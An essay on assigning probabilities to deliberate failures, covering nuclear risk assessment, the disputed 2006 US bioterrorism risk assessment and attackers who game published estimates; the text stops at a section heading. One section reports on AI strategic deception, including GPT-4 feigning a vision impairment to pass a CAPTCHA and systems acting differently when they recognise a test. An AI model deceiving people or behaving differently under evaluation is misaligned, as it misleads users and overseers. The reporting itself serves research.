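# Whether probabilities can be assigned to strategic and intentional failures

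## Accidents, intentional acts and three meanings of probability

An intentional failure is harm that an agent chose to cause. Terrorist attacks and sabotage are the standard cases. Strategic deception by an AI system, in which the system misleads its developers or users to reach a goal of its own, may be a newer one. Nuclear engineers have used numerical estimates of accident frequency since the 1970s. Security analysts have long disagreed about whether anyone can make such estimates for deliberate acts, and the disagreement now matters to people who judge the safety of AI systems.

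A cooling pump in a power station can fail by accident or through sabotage. Accidental failures come from wear, poor maintenance or dirt in a valve, and they do not depend on what the operator expects. Someone with records of a few hundred similar pumps can make a fair estimate of next year's breakdowns. An intruder who wants to wreck the station chooses which pump to break. He may wait for a night when the backup is out for repair, and he may switch to another target if he learns that the pump house is now guarded.

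Whether anyone can assign a probability to what an intruder will do is a separate question from whether a station's defence should depend on that probability. A security manager may have a sensible estimate and still be wise to build the fence without consulting it, while an official who has to divide a budget among fifty stations may need an estimate even if it is poor.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

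In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts break an accident into a sequence of events, give each event a probability and multiply the probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* sets out the steps. Analysts name the outcome they want to prevent, which for a nuclear plant is damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They list the initiating events that could lead to that damage, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. Then they work out which combinations of further failures would lead from each initiating event to core damage.

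The usual tool is an event tree, a branching diagram in which every branch has a probability. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event tree*, the tree starts from the initiating event and forks according to whether each plant system works or fails, until every path ends in safe recovery or core damage. For example, suppose that after a pipe breaks, the main pump fails to start with probability 0.01, and that if it fails, the backup pump also fails with probability 0.05. Both therefore fail with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or once in 2,000 pipe breaks. If such a pipe breaks once in a hundred years, the whole sequence occurs about once in 200,000 years. Analysts calculate the frequency of every sequence and add up the frequencies of those that end the same way. One assessment, for the Space Shuttle, had 5,000 event trees and two million branches, according to *Probabilistic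 Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010).

The 0.01 comes mostly from counting. In its work on individual plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in effect divides the number of times a component has failed by the number of times operators called on it or the hours it ran. One plant's record is often too short to be reliable, so analysts start from an industry-wide estimate and adjust it using the plant's own count. Suppose the industry estimate is weighted as if it were 4 failures in 500 starts, and the plant has had 2 failures in 100 starts. The combined estimate is 6 failures in 600 starts, or 0.01.

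The 0.05 needs more care because it is the probability that the backup fails *given that* the main pump has already failed. If the two pumps are in the same room, a flood can disable both, and analysts pay particular attention to common causes of this kind. Sabotage is also a common cause, but a deliberate one. If an intruder who wants the core to overheat breaks both pumps, neither 0.01 nor 0.05 applies, because the maintenance records, though accurate, cover accidental failures.

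Nuclear assessments already include operators' mistakes, with probabilities that analysts base on training, procedures and the conditions during an event. Deliberate attacks are harder to assess because an attacker, unlike an operator who misreads a gauge, may look for the branch of the event tree where a failure does most harm. A National Academies committee raised this objection in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), its review of the US government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment. The committee argued that event trees grew out of work on engineered systems, random hazards and acts of nature, and that the government's analysts had modeled terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events.

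### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Analysts of homeland security commonly carry the same arithmetic over to attacks with a short formula:

Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C

P(A), the threat, is the probability that somebody attempts the attack. P(S|A), the vulnerability, is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. C, the consequence, is the loss from a successful attack, measured in deaths, money or some other unit. Suppose a chemical depot has a 2% chance of being attacked in a given year, an attack has a 30% chance of success, and a successful attack would kill 500 people. The risk is 0.02 × 0.3 × 500, or 3 expected deaths a year. A fence that cuts the chance of success to 10% would reduce the risk to 1 expected death a year.

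P(A) is the weakest term. Guards can rehearse an attack and engineers can model a gas cloud, so the other terms have at least some basis in tests. But the fence's value is proportional to P(A). If the true chance of an attack is 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 50, the fence saves one life in fifty years and the money would probably be better spent elsewhere. Ezell and colleagues defend the formula but describe attack probabilities as the hardest part of it to estimate, because they depend on the motives, intentions and abilities of people who hide them. *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience* adds that there is little historical data and that future attacks need not resemble past ones.

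It is easier to compare the probabilities of two attacks than to estimate either one. An expert who cannot say how likely a nuclear attack is in the next ten years may still be fairly sure that a "dirty bomb" made with radioactive material from a hospital is more likely than an improvised nuclear device. If the expert can also say roughly how many times more likely, that is enough to divide a fixed budget between the two dangers, but not to decide how large the budget should be.

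### What a probability of attack can mean

Suppose an official announces that the probability of an attack on a particular power station next year is 2 per cent. Much of the dispute over such statements arises because people mean different things by "probability".

In one sense, a probability is a long-run frequency in repeated, comparable cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the strict form that the mathematician Richard von Mises gave this view. He defined probability only for a "collective", an imagined endless series of trials that meets two conditions. The proportion of each outcome must settle on a limit, and selecting trials by any rule based on earlier results must not change that limit. Coin tosses fit this definition well enough, but attacks probably do not, because attackers learn. If a group lies low after every failed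 attempt, attacks will be less frequent in the months after a failure than in other months, which violates the second condition.

Von Mises accepted that his definition left single cases without any probability. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". One station in one year is also a single case. A less strict frequentist could use the rate in a class of similar cases, but would have to choose the class. Attacks on nuclear stations, attacks on any power station in the country and attacks by the group the official has in mind will all give different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It also applies to pumps, but engineers have classes of pump (of the same make, on the same duty) whose past failure rates have predicted later ones well.

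Other theorists treat a probability as a degree of belief that can guide bets and other decisions. For the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a person's probability for an event was the rate at which they would exchange a sure sum for a prize that depends on the event. The official's 2 per cent then means that the official considers two cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the attack happens. The statistician Leonard Savage, following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, showed how to derive such numbers from a person's preferences among options, provided those preferences satisfy certain consistency rules. A person can have a probability in this sense without any record of past attacks.

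The probabilities do have to be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives 10 per cent to an attack by truck, 10 per cent to an attack by boat and 15 per cent to "one or the other", when the two cannot both happen. A bettor can sell him a ticket on each attack for 20 cents in total, with each ticket paying $1 if that attack happens, and buy from him for 15 cents a ticket that pays $1 if either happens. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 5 cents whatever happens. But consistency is a weak demand. Strict followers of de Finetti add only a rule for updating on new evidence, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, permits opinions that most people would call crazy.

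Ezell and colleagues defend assigning probabilities to terrorist attacks on this basis, quoting the engineer George Apostolakis: "Probability is always a measure of degree of belief." Their best evidence that the numbers are useful is a case from 1951, when American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, told State Department staff that he had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour. They had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent then asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against. Numbers would have revealed the disagreement but would not have shown which of the analysts was right.

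A probability of attack can also be the output of a model of how the attacker chooses. The analyst writes down what the attacker wants, what his options are and what he knows, and calculates what he would do, instead of asking anyone how likely the attack is. This can be drawn as a decision tree, in which some branches are choices that serve the chooser's aim and others are random. Suppose an attacker wants to cause as many deaths as possible. An attack on the depot has a 30% chance of killing 500 people, for an expected 150 deaths, and an attack on a railway station has a 60% chance of killing 200, for an expected 120. The model therefore gives the attack on the depot a probability of 1. If the fence is built, the expected deaths at the depot drop to 50, and he attacks the railway station instead.

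Such a model can produce probabilities between 0 and 1 when the analyst is unsure of the attacker's aims. If the analyst thinks it 70 per cent likely that the attacker wants deaths and 30 per cent likely that he wants publicity, which only the railway station would bring, then before the fence goes up the model gives the depot a 70 per cent probability of being the target. That figure is the analyst's own degree of belief about the attacker's motives. The analyst must still use judgement, but about what the attacker wants rather than whether he will attack, which may or may not be easier to answer. In game theory, probabilities can also arise because the attacker himself chooses at random so that nobody can anticipate him.

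Critics of attack probabilities often say that adversarial acts have no stable frequency. This is plausible for many kinds of attack, but it directly rules out only a probability in von Mises's sense. An official who reports a degree of belief does not claim that a frequency exists, and neither does an analyst who computes an attacker's choice from assumed goals. To refute the official, a critic has to show that the belief is badly informed or that it goes out of date as soon as anyone acts on it. To refute the analyst, the critic has to show that the attacker has different goals or reasons differently.

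The missing frequency still matters indirectly, because people use frequencies to find out whether their confidence was justified. Ramsey argued that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome generally equals the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against outcomes every day, while an expert on attacks that have never happened gets almost no such feedback.

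Many critics of attack probabilities have in mind a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. In his terms, the pump is a risk and the intruder is very likely an uncertainty. A follower of Savage would reply that anyone who has to choose between a fence and no fence reveals some degree of belief by choosing. The debate continues, and *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (2026) argues for a measure of uncertainty that is not a probability. Probabilities must add up to one, so an analyst has to reserve some for possibilities that nobody has thought of, and tends to reserve too little. This is a serious worry when an adversary has an incentive to find new methods of attack.

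### Strategic deception by AI systems

An AI system can mislead people without any purpose behind it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model could produce this same sentence for any of three reasons. It may lack the facts and generate something plausible. It may have picked up mixed evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves.

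Only the last is strategic deception. Shi and colleagues require evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and that it selects the misleading output for that reason. They leave open whether the system has beliefs or intentions in the human sense. Their definition also covers a system that lies to carry out a task somebody gave it, as when GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. "Scheming" usually refers more narrowly to deception that serves the system's own goal.

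Researchers cannot tell from the output alone which explanation is right, so they change the incentives and see whether the false statements change with them, read the model's written reasoning, compare what it said it would do with what it did, or probe its internal representations. If the false statements are plain errors, they resemble pump failures, and a tester can count them over a large set of questions to estimate the probability of one on similar questions. If they serve a goal, their rate may depend on whether they would achieve it on a given occasion and on whether the system recognises that it is being tested.

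A system's capability is whether it could do something if it tried, and its propensity is how often it does the thing when it could. Roughly, propensity takes the place of P(A) in the security formula, and capability helps determine P(S|A). A single success can establish a capability, but measuring a propensity takes many trials in conditions that resemble those where people will use the system.

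The evidence on strategic deception is not yet expressed as a probability. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated strategic deception "weakly plausible". They state that this label grades the strength and direction of the evidence and does not estimate likelihood. Several experiments produced behaviour that looked like scheming, but the reviewers could not tell whether it was deception in pursuit of a goal or pattern matching under artificial prompts.

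People who defend against intentional failures use several methods. Some ask experts for the probability of an attack, as the US government did for bioterrorism in 2006. Others extrapolate from the number of similar past acts, as an engineer would with pump failures, or predict the attack from the attacker's goals. Nuclear regulators also use a method that needs no probability of attack. They write a design basis threat, which describes the numbers, equipment and skills of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. Similarly, AI developers can try to estimate how often a system would deceive them, or assume that it will and test how much it could get away with.

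## Expert-estimated attack probabilities in the 2006 US bioterrorism assessment

A presidential directive of April 2004 required the US government to assess the threat from biological weapons every two years, so that officials could decide which vaccines, detectors and research to fund. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first assessment in 2006. Its contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, used an event tree, a method from nuclear safety, with experts' estimates of what terrorists would do. The assessment is classified, so outsiders know it mainly through a review by the National Research Council of the National Academies and the briefing slides that DHS attached to its reply to that review.

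### How the assessment worked

The analysts aimed to rank 28 biological agents by the number of deaths that attacks on the United States could be expected to cause in a year, under the conditions of 2006 to 2010. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a commentary by Parnell, Borio and three other members of the review committee, reports that 27 of the agents were natural pathogens and one was a strain of anthrax engineered to resist several drugs.

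The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* lists the event tree's 17 stages in order. The first was how often four kinds of attacker would start preparing an attack: international groups, state-sponsored groups, domestic groups, and individuals or small cells. The attacker then chose among eight kinds of target (such as a large open building, a water supply or letters), the 28 agents and nine ways of releasing them. The next stages covered obtaining, growing, concentrating, drying and moving the agent. The authorities might stop the plot at four points. The last two stages covered whether the attacker would strike again and whether anyone would notice the release. The attacker decided 12 of the stages, but every branch had a probability, whether it represented a choice or chance.

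Multiplying the options at all 17 stages gives just over a billion paths, or about 36 million for each agent. Many paths end early because the police catch the attacker or he fails to make the agent. According to the National Research Council, the smallest agent tree that DHS reported had 1,184 scenarios and the largest had 192,928. Battelle's slides give more than 35 million scenarios in the complete tree for anthrax alone, of which 870,000 escaped interdiction and had a probability above zero. The two counts presumably follow different rules about which paths to include.

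The choice of agent shows how the analysts arrived at a number. According to the slides that DHS (2008) attached to its reply, experts from the intelligence agencies made a coarse ranking of the agents, based mainly on "familiarity". Battelle scored each agent on lethality, stability and ease of acquisition, and then combined the two:

Probability of selection = (expert rating)^0.6 × (agent characteristics)^0.4

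The exponents give the experts' ratings somewhat more weight than the agents' characteristics. If the experts rate agent A four times as likely as agent B, but B scores four times as high on its characteristics, then A comes out 4^0.6 ÷ 4^0.4, or about 1.3, times as likely as B.

Battelle also wanted to know how unsure the experts were. It first planned to split each choice into a chain of yes-or-no questions (how likely is theft by an insider, and if it is not that, how likely is theft by an outsider?) and to ask for a low and a high value each time. The experts found these conditional questions difficult, so they divided the probability among all the options at once. They rarely gave enough information to determine the spread around each number. When they didn't, Battelle's statisticians made each distribution as wide as possible while keeping a single peak.

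The analysts then ran the tree for one agent at a time, assuming that the attacker had chosen that agent. They drew a value for every branch probability from its distribution, so the chance of an insider theft might be 0.25 in one draw and 0.35 in the next. For each set of values, they multiplied the probabilities along every path, weighted the deaths at the end of the path by the result, and added up the weighted deaths. They did this 500 times per agent, using a sampling method that spreads the draws evenly over each distribution, and then weighted the results by the probability that an attacker would choose that agent.

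The estimates of deaths came from separate models of how much of the agent an attacker could produce, how it would disperse, how many people it would infect and how many infected people doctors could save. These models also relied partly on expert judgement. The assessment had nearly 140,000 different distributions of consequences for anthrax.

In the end, officials saw a chart with 28 vertical bars, one per agent. On each bar, a dot marked the mean risk, and ticks marked the 5th and 95th percentiles. DHS had divided every figure by the total mean risk of all the agents, so the means added to 1. For example, if three agents were expected to cause 60, 30 and 10 deaths a year, the chart would show 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

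### What the review committee objected to

DHS requested the review, and the committee began work in August 2006. Its final report, published in 2008, made 13 recommendations. The central objection was that DHS had treated attackers' choices as random events. The National Research Council pointed out that if scientists discovered an agent was far more or far less deadly than previously thought, the consequence model would change completely, but all the probabilities in the tree would stay the same, so the modeled attacker would choose that agent exactly as often as before.

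The committee called the probabilities "retrospective" because they depended on what had already happened, whereas a terrorist is "prospective" and keeps adjusting his tactics to exploit whatever weakness he sees. The National Research Council therefore concluded that, for problems this complex, the likelihood of each choice open to an attacker "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would have to derive the attacker's choices from his aims, as in a decision tree.

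The committee did not deny that an expert could in principle supply a good number, but the expert would have to understand all the attacker's alternatives and where each one led. The committee thought this very difficult for a process with 17 stages and saw no evidence that anyone had attempted it. Each agent's tree needed at least 5,448 distinct probabilities, many of them conditional on several earlier choices. An expert might be asked, in effect, how likely a domestic group is to dry its anthrax with medium-grade equipment, given that the group plans to release it in a stadium from a moving vehicle.

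DHS had asked the committee whether newer ways of handling large uncertainties, such as fuzzy logic and possibility analysis, deserved consideration. The committee replied that probability theory is "suited to the task" and that no alternative is needed. It objected to the "exclusive use" of subjective estimates for terrorists' decisions and recommended developing other models in addition to event trees. It sketched three, all of which calculate the attacker's choice from his objectives.

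The committee wanted to drop one probability altogether, the frequency with which terrorists start an attack, which it called a distracting embellishment. It reasoned that any detected attack, successful or not, would change the assumptions behind the figure and force DHS to estimate the whole tree again. Analysts would use the remaining model to assess hypothetical attacks designed to evade American defences, without predicting whether anyone would launch them. They could not use such a model to decide how much to spend on bioterrorism relative to, say, influenza. The first stage of the tree also separated states from lone individuals, who would presumably choose different agents, so removing it would lose that information unless the analysts put it back elsewhere.

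#### Normalisation

The National Research Council judged that dividing each agent's expected deaths by the total made the results "essentially useless" for managing risk. It imagined that the United States invents a cheap detector for biological agents, installs it as widely as smoke alarms and cuts the expected deaths from every agent to a third. In the example of three agents, 60, 30 and 10 deaths become 20, 10 and about 3, but the published chart would still show 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 because each agent's share of the total is unchanged.

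This criticism is sound for the chart but weak for the calculation behind it. Shares, like other relative estimates, can guide the division of a fixed budget among the agents, but they cannot help compare a vaccine for one disease with a detector that works against all of them. DHS could have shown the detector's effect by dividing the new figures by the old total, but nobody outside the project could do so because the assessment did not give the total.

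#### Needless complexity

The committee also showed that the laborious sampling of probabilities made no difference to the main result. Suppose experts are unsure whether the chance of a certain choice is 10 or 30 per cent and consider the two equally likely. If the choice leads to 1,000 deaths, the expected number is half of 100 plus half of 300, or 200. An expert who simply said 20 per cent would have produced the same answer. The same is true of the whole distribution of deaths, and not just its mean:

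f(x) = E(p1) × f1(x) + E(p2) × f2(x) + ...

Here f1(x) is the distribution of deaths if the first option occurs, and E(p1) is the average of the probabilities that experts consider possible for that option. Because the formula depends on the experts' uncertainty only through this average, the committee recommended asking them for one probability per branch.

DHS accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion. It replied that the ranges showed officials which agents really differed in risk, and that without them readers would have taken a ranking from 1 to 28 as firm. That is a good reason to show uncertainty, but it would be more persuasive if the ranges had come from the experts. Battelle's statisticians set most of the spreads, so the width of the ranges reflected a convention about the shape of the curves at least as much as anyone's uncertainty about terrorists.

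#### An arithmetical error

The committee found at least one clear mistake, in the formula for the expected number of repeated attacks. If each further attack has probability λ of escaping interdiction, the expected total after one successful attack is 1 ÷ (1 − λ), which is 10 attacks when λ is 0.9. The assessment's formula gives 1.25, and Battelle's proposed correction gives 91.

DHS conceded the error but disputed its importance. The average values of λ in the assessment were 0.56 and 0.64, depending on where the attacker produced the agent, and at those values the formula used overstated the number of attacks by a factor of about two. The factor was the same for all the agents, so it cancelled out when the analysts divided by the total and did not affect the ranking. But the episode supports the committee's case against normalisation, since a twofold error in the absolute risk could not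 be seen in the published results.

#### The weight of a few estimates

Three agents together accounted for about 80 per cent of the probability of selection, but readers of the assessment could not easily find this out. The committee wanted DHS to print each agent's selection probability beside its risk. An agent can rank high because it would kill many people or because a few experts think terrorists favour it. An official about to buy a vaccine would want to know which reason applies.

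The committee concluded that DHS should not base decisions on the tool until it had corrected the deficiencies. It also advised against extending the method to chemical and radiological weapons, which DHS was preparing to do under a later directive.

### Small probabilities and the attacks of 11 September

In their commentary, Parnell and colleagues argued that the method would have led officials to dismiss the risk of the attacks of 11 September 2001 as insignificant. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda's choosing the World Trade Center as its target and another to its choosing aircraft as its weapon. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have produced a very small number. But the terrorists picked the best target and weapon they could find, without assigning probabilities to their own choices.

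The illustration leaves out the last step of the arithmetic, which is to add up the expected deaths across all the combinations. Suppose experts had put the chance of a major attack in a given year at 10 per cent and spread it evenly over 1,000 combinations of target and weapon, each of which would kill 3,000 people. Each combination has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and contributes only 0.3 expected deaths. Together they contribute 300, which is 10 per cent of 3,000, so dividing the risk among more combinations does not change the total.

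The committee's own report notes that the DHS analysts calculated the risk of each agent by summing over all its scenarios, and that a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion once the attacker had chosen the agent. Probabilities that small are weak evidence about the danger of an attack, because they depend mostly on how finely the analysts divided the event tree. The published results were shares of a total, so they could not have shown that bioterrorism as a whole was negligible.

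The assessment's probabilities can understate the danger if they ignore an attacker's reasons for preferring some branches to others. This is a real fault, though not quite the one that Parnell and colleagues describe. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 combinations would kill 3,000 people each, and the other 990 would kill 30 each. If the experts still spread the 10 per cent evenly, the expected number of deaths is about 6. If the attacker can identify the 10 deadliest combinations and chooses one of them, it is 300. The assessment would then understate the expected deaths by a factor of 50.

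Defences cause a similar problem even when the experts start with the right numbers. Suppose they correctly believe that an attacker is 90 per cent likely to use one agent, which would kill 3,000 people, and 10 per cent likely to use another, which would kill 2,500. The expected toll of an attack is 2,950. The government then buys a vaccine that makes the first agent harmless. With fixed probabilities, the expected toll falls to 250, but if the attacker reads about the vaccine and switches to the second agent, the toll is 2,500. Bioterrorists might not switch so easily, because a group that has spent two years learning to grow one organism may not be able to start on a second. The 2006 tree had no way to represent how readily an attacker would switch.

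### The reply from DHS

DHS received a draft of the report in January 2008 for a security check and responded with a long rebuttal. DHS (2008) argued that the committee had misunderstood much of the assessment and had no grounds for telling the government to set it aside.

DHS's best point was that a probability can reflect an attacker's intelligence even if the diagram does not. The analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed terrorists' aims and decision processes, and they weighed the likely consequences when giving their judgements. When Steve Bennett, who managed the programme, explained this at a meeting in February 2007, committee member Stephen Pollock agreed that it was entirely possible. DHS complained that the final report left out Pollock's view.

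Pollock was surely right that experts can consider an attacker's aims when they estimate a probability. A chess player who says that her opponent will probably castle has thought about what the opponent wants, even if she reports only a percentage. The formula for choosing an agent also gave some weight to lethality, so the National Academies' claim that the probabilities were independent of the consequences is a little too strong. But the surviving evidence suggests that the experts' reasoning was fairly thin. They ranked the agents mainly by familiarity, and the documents the committee saw indicated that most of the experts consulted were Battelle's own staff. Even an estimate that accounts for the attacker's aims is a single fixed number based on his best choice against the defences of 2006, so an official cannot learn from it what he would do if those defences changed.

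DHS also pointed to a parallel study that the committee had largely ignored. As part of the 2006 assessment, its analysts had scored the agents by multi-criteria decision analysis, a simpler method that rates each option on several criteria and combines the ratings. The study took up 58 pages of the assessment, but the committee's draft covered it in three sentences. It confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities from the event tree. This agreement suggests that the ranking did not depend on some quirk of the tree's 17 stages. It is weaker evidence that the ranking was right, because two methods that draw on similar data and similar experts, as these probably did, will tend to share the same mistakes about terrorists. The agreement also raises the question of what the elaborate tree added, since a much simpler method gave mostly the same answer.

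DHS's more serious objection to the alternative models was that they assume an attacker who knows which choices will do the most damage. DHS thought this unrealistic for biological weapons. Many of the steps in such an attack are unintuitive, and even the US government, after a decade of building computer models, could not always predict the consequences. An attacker's decision depends on the damage he *believes* he will do. To model that, analysts would need to know what terrorists think about the effects of each agent, and DHS said that no such data existed. The committee's rule would therefore still require analysts to guess, but about attackers' beliefs.

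The committee had partly anticipated this. It called its proposed estimates conservative, meaning they would tend to overstate the danger, and considered this an advantage in planning a defence. Such estimates work well enough for deciding how strong a defence should be, but they are poor forecasts of what terrorists will do, for the reason DHS gave. A government that prepared only for the most damaging attack might neglect a cruder one that was much more likely.

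The remaining argument was about the committee's consistency. DHS quoted the committee's interim report of early 2007 as calling the methodology "adequate but incomplete" and, for the most part, in line with accepted practice in other fields of risk analysis. A year later the committee recommended against using it. The committee said it had not received the full assessment until after the interim report. DHS answered that, according to its security records, it had sent copies to the chairman, another key member and the Academies' headquarters in October 2006. In any case, the committee had known from its first meeting how DHS obtained the probabilities. The change of verdict does look abrupt, but saying that the methodology followed accepted practice in other fields was limited praise, because the committee's main complaint was that those fields don't deal with adversaries.

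DHS seems to have had the stronger argument on some points. The committee criticised an epidemic model as too complex for the available data, and DHS replied that this model was planned for the 2008 edition. In 2006 its analysts had used modelling of that type only for the six contagious agents. DHS also reported that its main customer at the White House had told the committee that relative rankings were useful to him. It added that removing the normalisation would take "a push of a button".

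### The defence by Ezell and von Winterfeldt

DHS also sought outside support, commissioning a technical note from Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a centre for research on the economics of terrorism at the University of Southern California. In May 2008 they sent the note to the president of the National Academy of Sciences with a letter, which DHS included among the attachments to its reply.

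Ezell and von Winterfeldt argued mainly that every probability depends on what the person giving it knows at the time. An engineer estimating the probability that a pump will fail assumes a certain maintenance schedule, and an analyst estimating the probability of an attack assumes certain defences and terrorist motivations. They saw no fundamental difference between the two. In their view, the analyst should estimate probabilities for a baseline of present defences and intentions, then revise them whenever the defences change. Von Winterfeldt had done this in a study of shoulder-fired missiles, where he found that fitting countermeasures to airliners would strongly deter terrorists from attacking them.

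This answers the charge that attack probabilities are meaningless because they shift, but it is less convincing as a justification of the 2006 tree. Re-estimating is practical when a study has a handful of probabilities and one proposed defence. DHS meant its assessment to compare many possible defences, and each agent's tree had thousands of conditional probabilities. To follow the advice, DHS would have had to bring the experts back for every vaccine, detector and quarantine plan. A model that calculates the attacker's response, whatever its other weaknesses, can account for each defence without new interviews.

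Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for terrorism. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about relying on these methods exclusively and wanted to supplement them with others. The poll shows that the committee did not speak for the whole profession, but it does not vindicate the 2006 assessment. Ezell and von Winterfeldt acknowledged in their letter that the specialists had answered about the methods in general and did not necessarily know that assessment.

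Both sides also had some stake in the outcome. Von Winterfeldt's centre was helping Battelle design the interviews with experts for the next edition, and one of the alternatives the committee proposed was a model that its chairman, Gregory Parnell, had been presenting at conferences.

The dispute was partly about terminology. Ezell and von Winterfeldt counted decision trees as a form of probabilistic risk assessment, along with event trees and several other diagrams. The committee used the term for the event tree that DHS had built and recommended decision trees as a remedy. Ezell and von Winterfeldt's claim that probabilistic risk assessment was useful therefore did not quite contradict the committee's claim that it was the wrong framework "as used" by DHS. Both sides accepted probabilities, event trees and the use of several models together. They disagreed over whether experts' estimates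 of an attacker's choices were good enough to act on while better models were being developed.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt developed their case in the 2010 paper that also defended the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula. Bennett, who managed the DHS programme, joined them as a co-author.

### What changed in the 2008 edition

DHS kept the event tree for its second assessment. It told the committee in February 2007 that the budget, the schedule and the presidential directives left no time for a different approach, though it agreed that others were worth considering in the longer run.

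Most of the changes concerned how experts gave their numbers. DHS planned to hold at least two sessions, a week or two apart, modeled on those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had used for reactor accidents. In the first session, the experts would receive training and share what they knew. They would then look for further evidence, compare it, and give their estimates individually, while software showed them the resulting curves as they spoke. DHS also intended to consult specialists in the psychology of terrorism alongside intelligence analysts.

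The new software let experts answer in relative terms. An expert might say that terrorists would most likely isolate an agent from nature, and that theft with an insider's help was 25 per cent less likely than that, theft by an outsider 50 per cent less likely and purchase 75 per cent less likely. The program converted these answers into probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The expert could then widen or narrow the curves to match his confidence, which should have supplied the spreads missing in 2006. DHS also planned to ask about agents and targets in both orders, since some attackers may choose a weapon first and others a target.

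DHS changed the assessment in response to two of the committee's criticisms. It replaced the faulty calculation for repeated attacks with intelligence analysts' estimates of how many attacks would succeed, allowing for heightened security after the first. It also added damage to agriculture and the wider economy to the consequences it counted, which had been limited to deaths, illnesses and direct costs.

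The results remained relative, but DHS calculated them differently, with help from Pollock. In 2006 it had divided each agent's risk by the average total. Now it calculated each agent's share separately within every sampled version of the tree and reported the range of those shares, so no agent's range could extend above 100 per cent of the risk. DHS was surprised that the committee condemned normalisation after Pollock, one of its own members, had helped to improve it, but someone can help to calculate shares correctly without believing that shares are enough.

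Parnell and colleagues wrote in late 2008 that none of the changes in the new edition would alter the committee's assessment of the method. That seems too dismissive of the better interviews, which addressed a weakness of the 2006 numbers. But they were right on the central point, because experts still supplied the probabilities of the attackers' choices as inputs. DHS said it had planned and budgeted for several projects on decision models of bioterrorism in the 2009 financial year.

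## How an attacker's choices can defeat the defender's probabilities

Ezell and von Winterfeldt saw no fundamental difference between estimating the chance that a pump will fail and estimating the chance of an attack. Gerald Brown, an operations researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and the risk analyst Tony Cox thought this view mistaken and dangerous. They argued this in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), using small invented examples. In these examples, even a well-trained and unbiased expert can give a sensible probability and still lead the defender to a poor decision. The attacker reads the defender's estimate in some examples, while in others he never sees it but knows more than the defender about his own plans or people.

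### When the attacker reads the estimate

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker gets hold of the list. He reasons that the defender will have prepared for the top two and that the bottom two are probably too difficult, so he chooses the one in the middle. The two attacks the experts ranked as most likely now have no chance of happening. If the experts notice this and move the middle attack to the top, he will choose whichever attack is now in the middle. Brown and Cox call such an estimate self-defeating.

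An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose the attacker has little idea which of his plans would work and trusts the defender's experts more than his own judgement, so he attempts whichever plan they rank as most likely to succeed. The experts will then predict every attack correctly, but Brown and Cox point out that a random ranking would predict them just as well if the attacker followed it.

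Public warnings may have drawn al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* quotes an April 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the group's leaders, to the head of its military committee. He wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying about how easy they were to make. He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who had held up a five-pound packet of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax would kill half the population of Washington. In May 1999 al-Qaeda started a programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, but the microbiologist it recruited never obtained a dangerous strain. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, attributed the group's interest instead to the 1995 nerve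 gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The message is fair evidence that public warnings can direct an attacker's attention, but it doesn't show an attacker acting on a published probability, since Cohen did not give one.

Governments can keep their estimates secret, as DHS did with the 2006 assessment, but an attacker who sees guards at one port and none at another can still work out roughly what the defender expects.

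### Forecasts that stay true after publication

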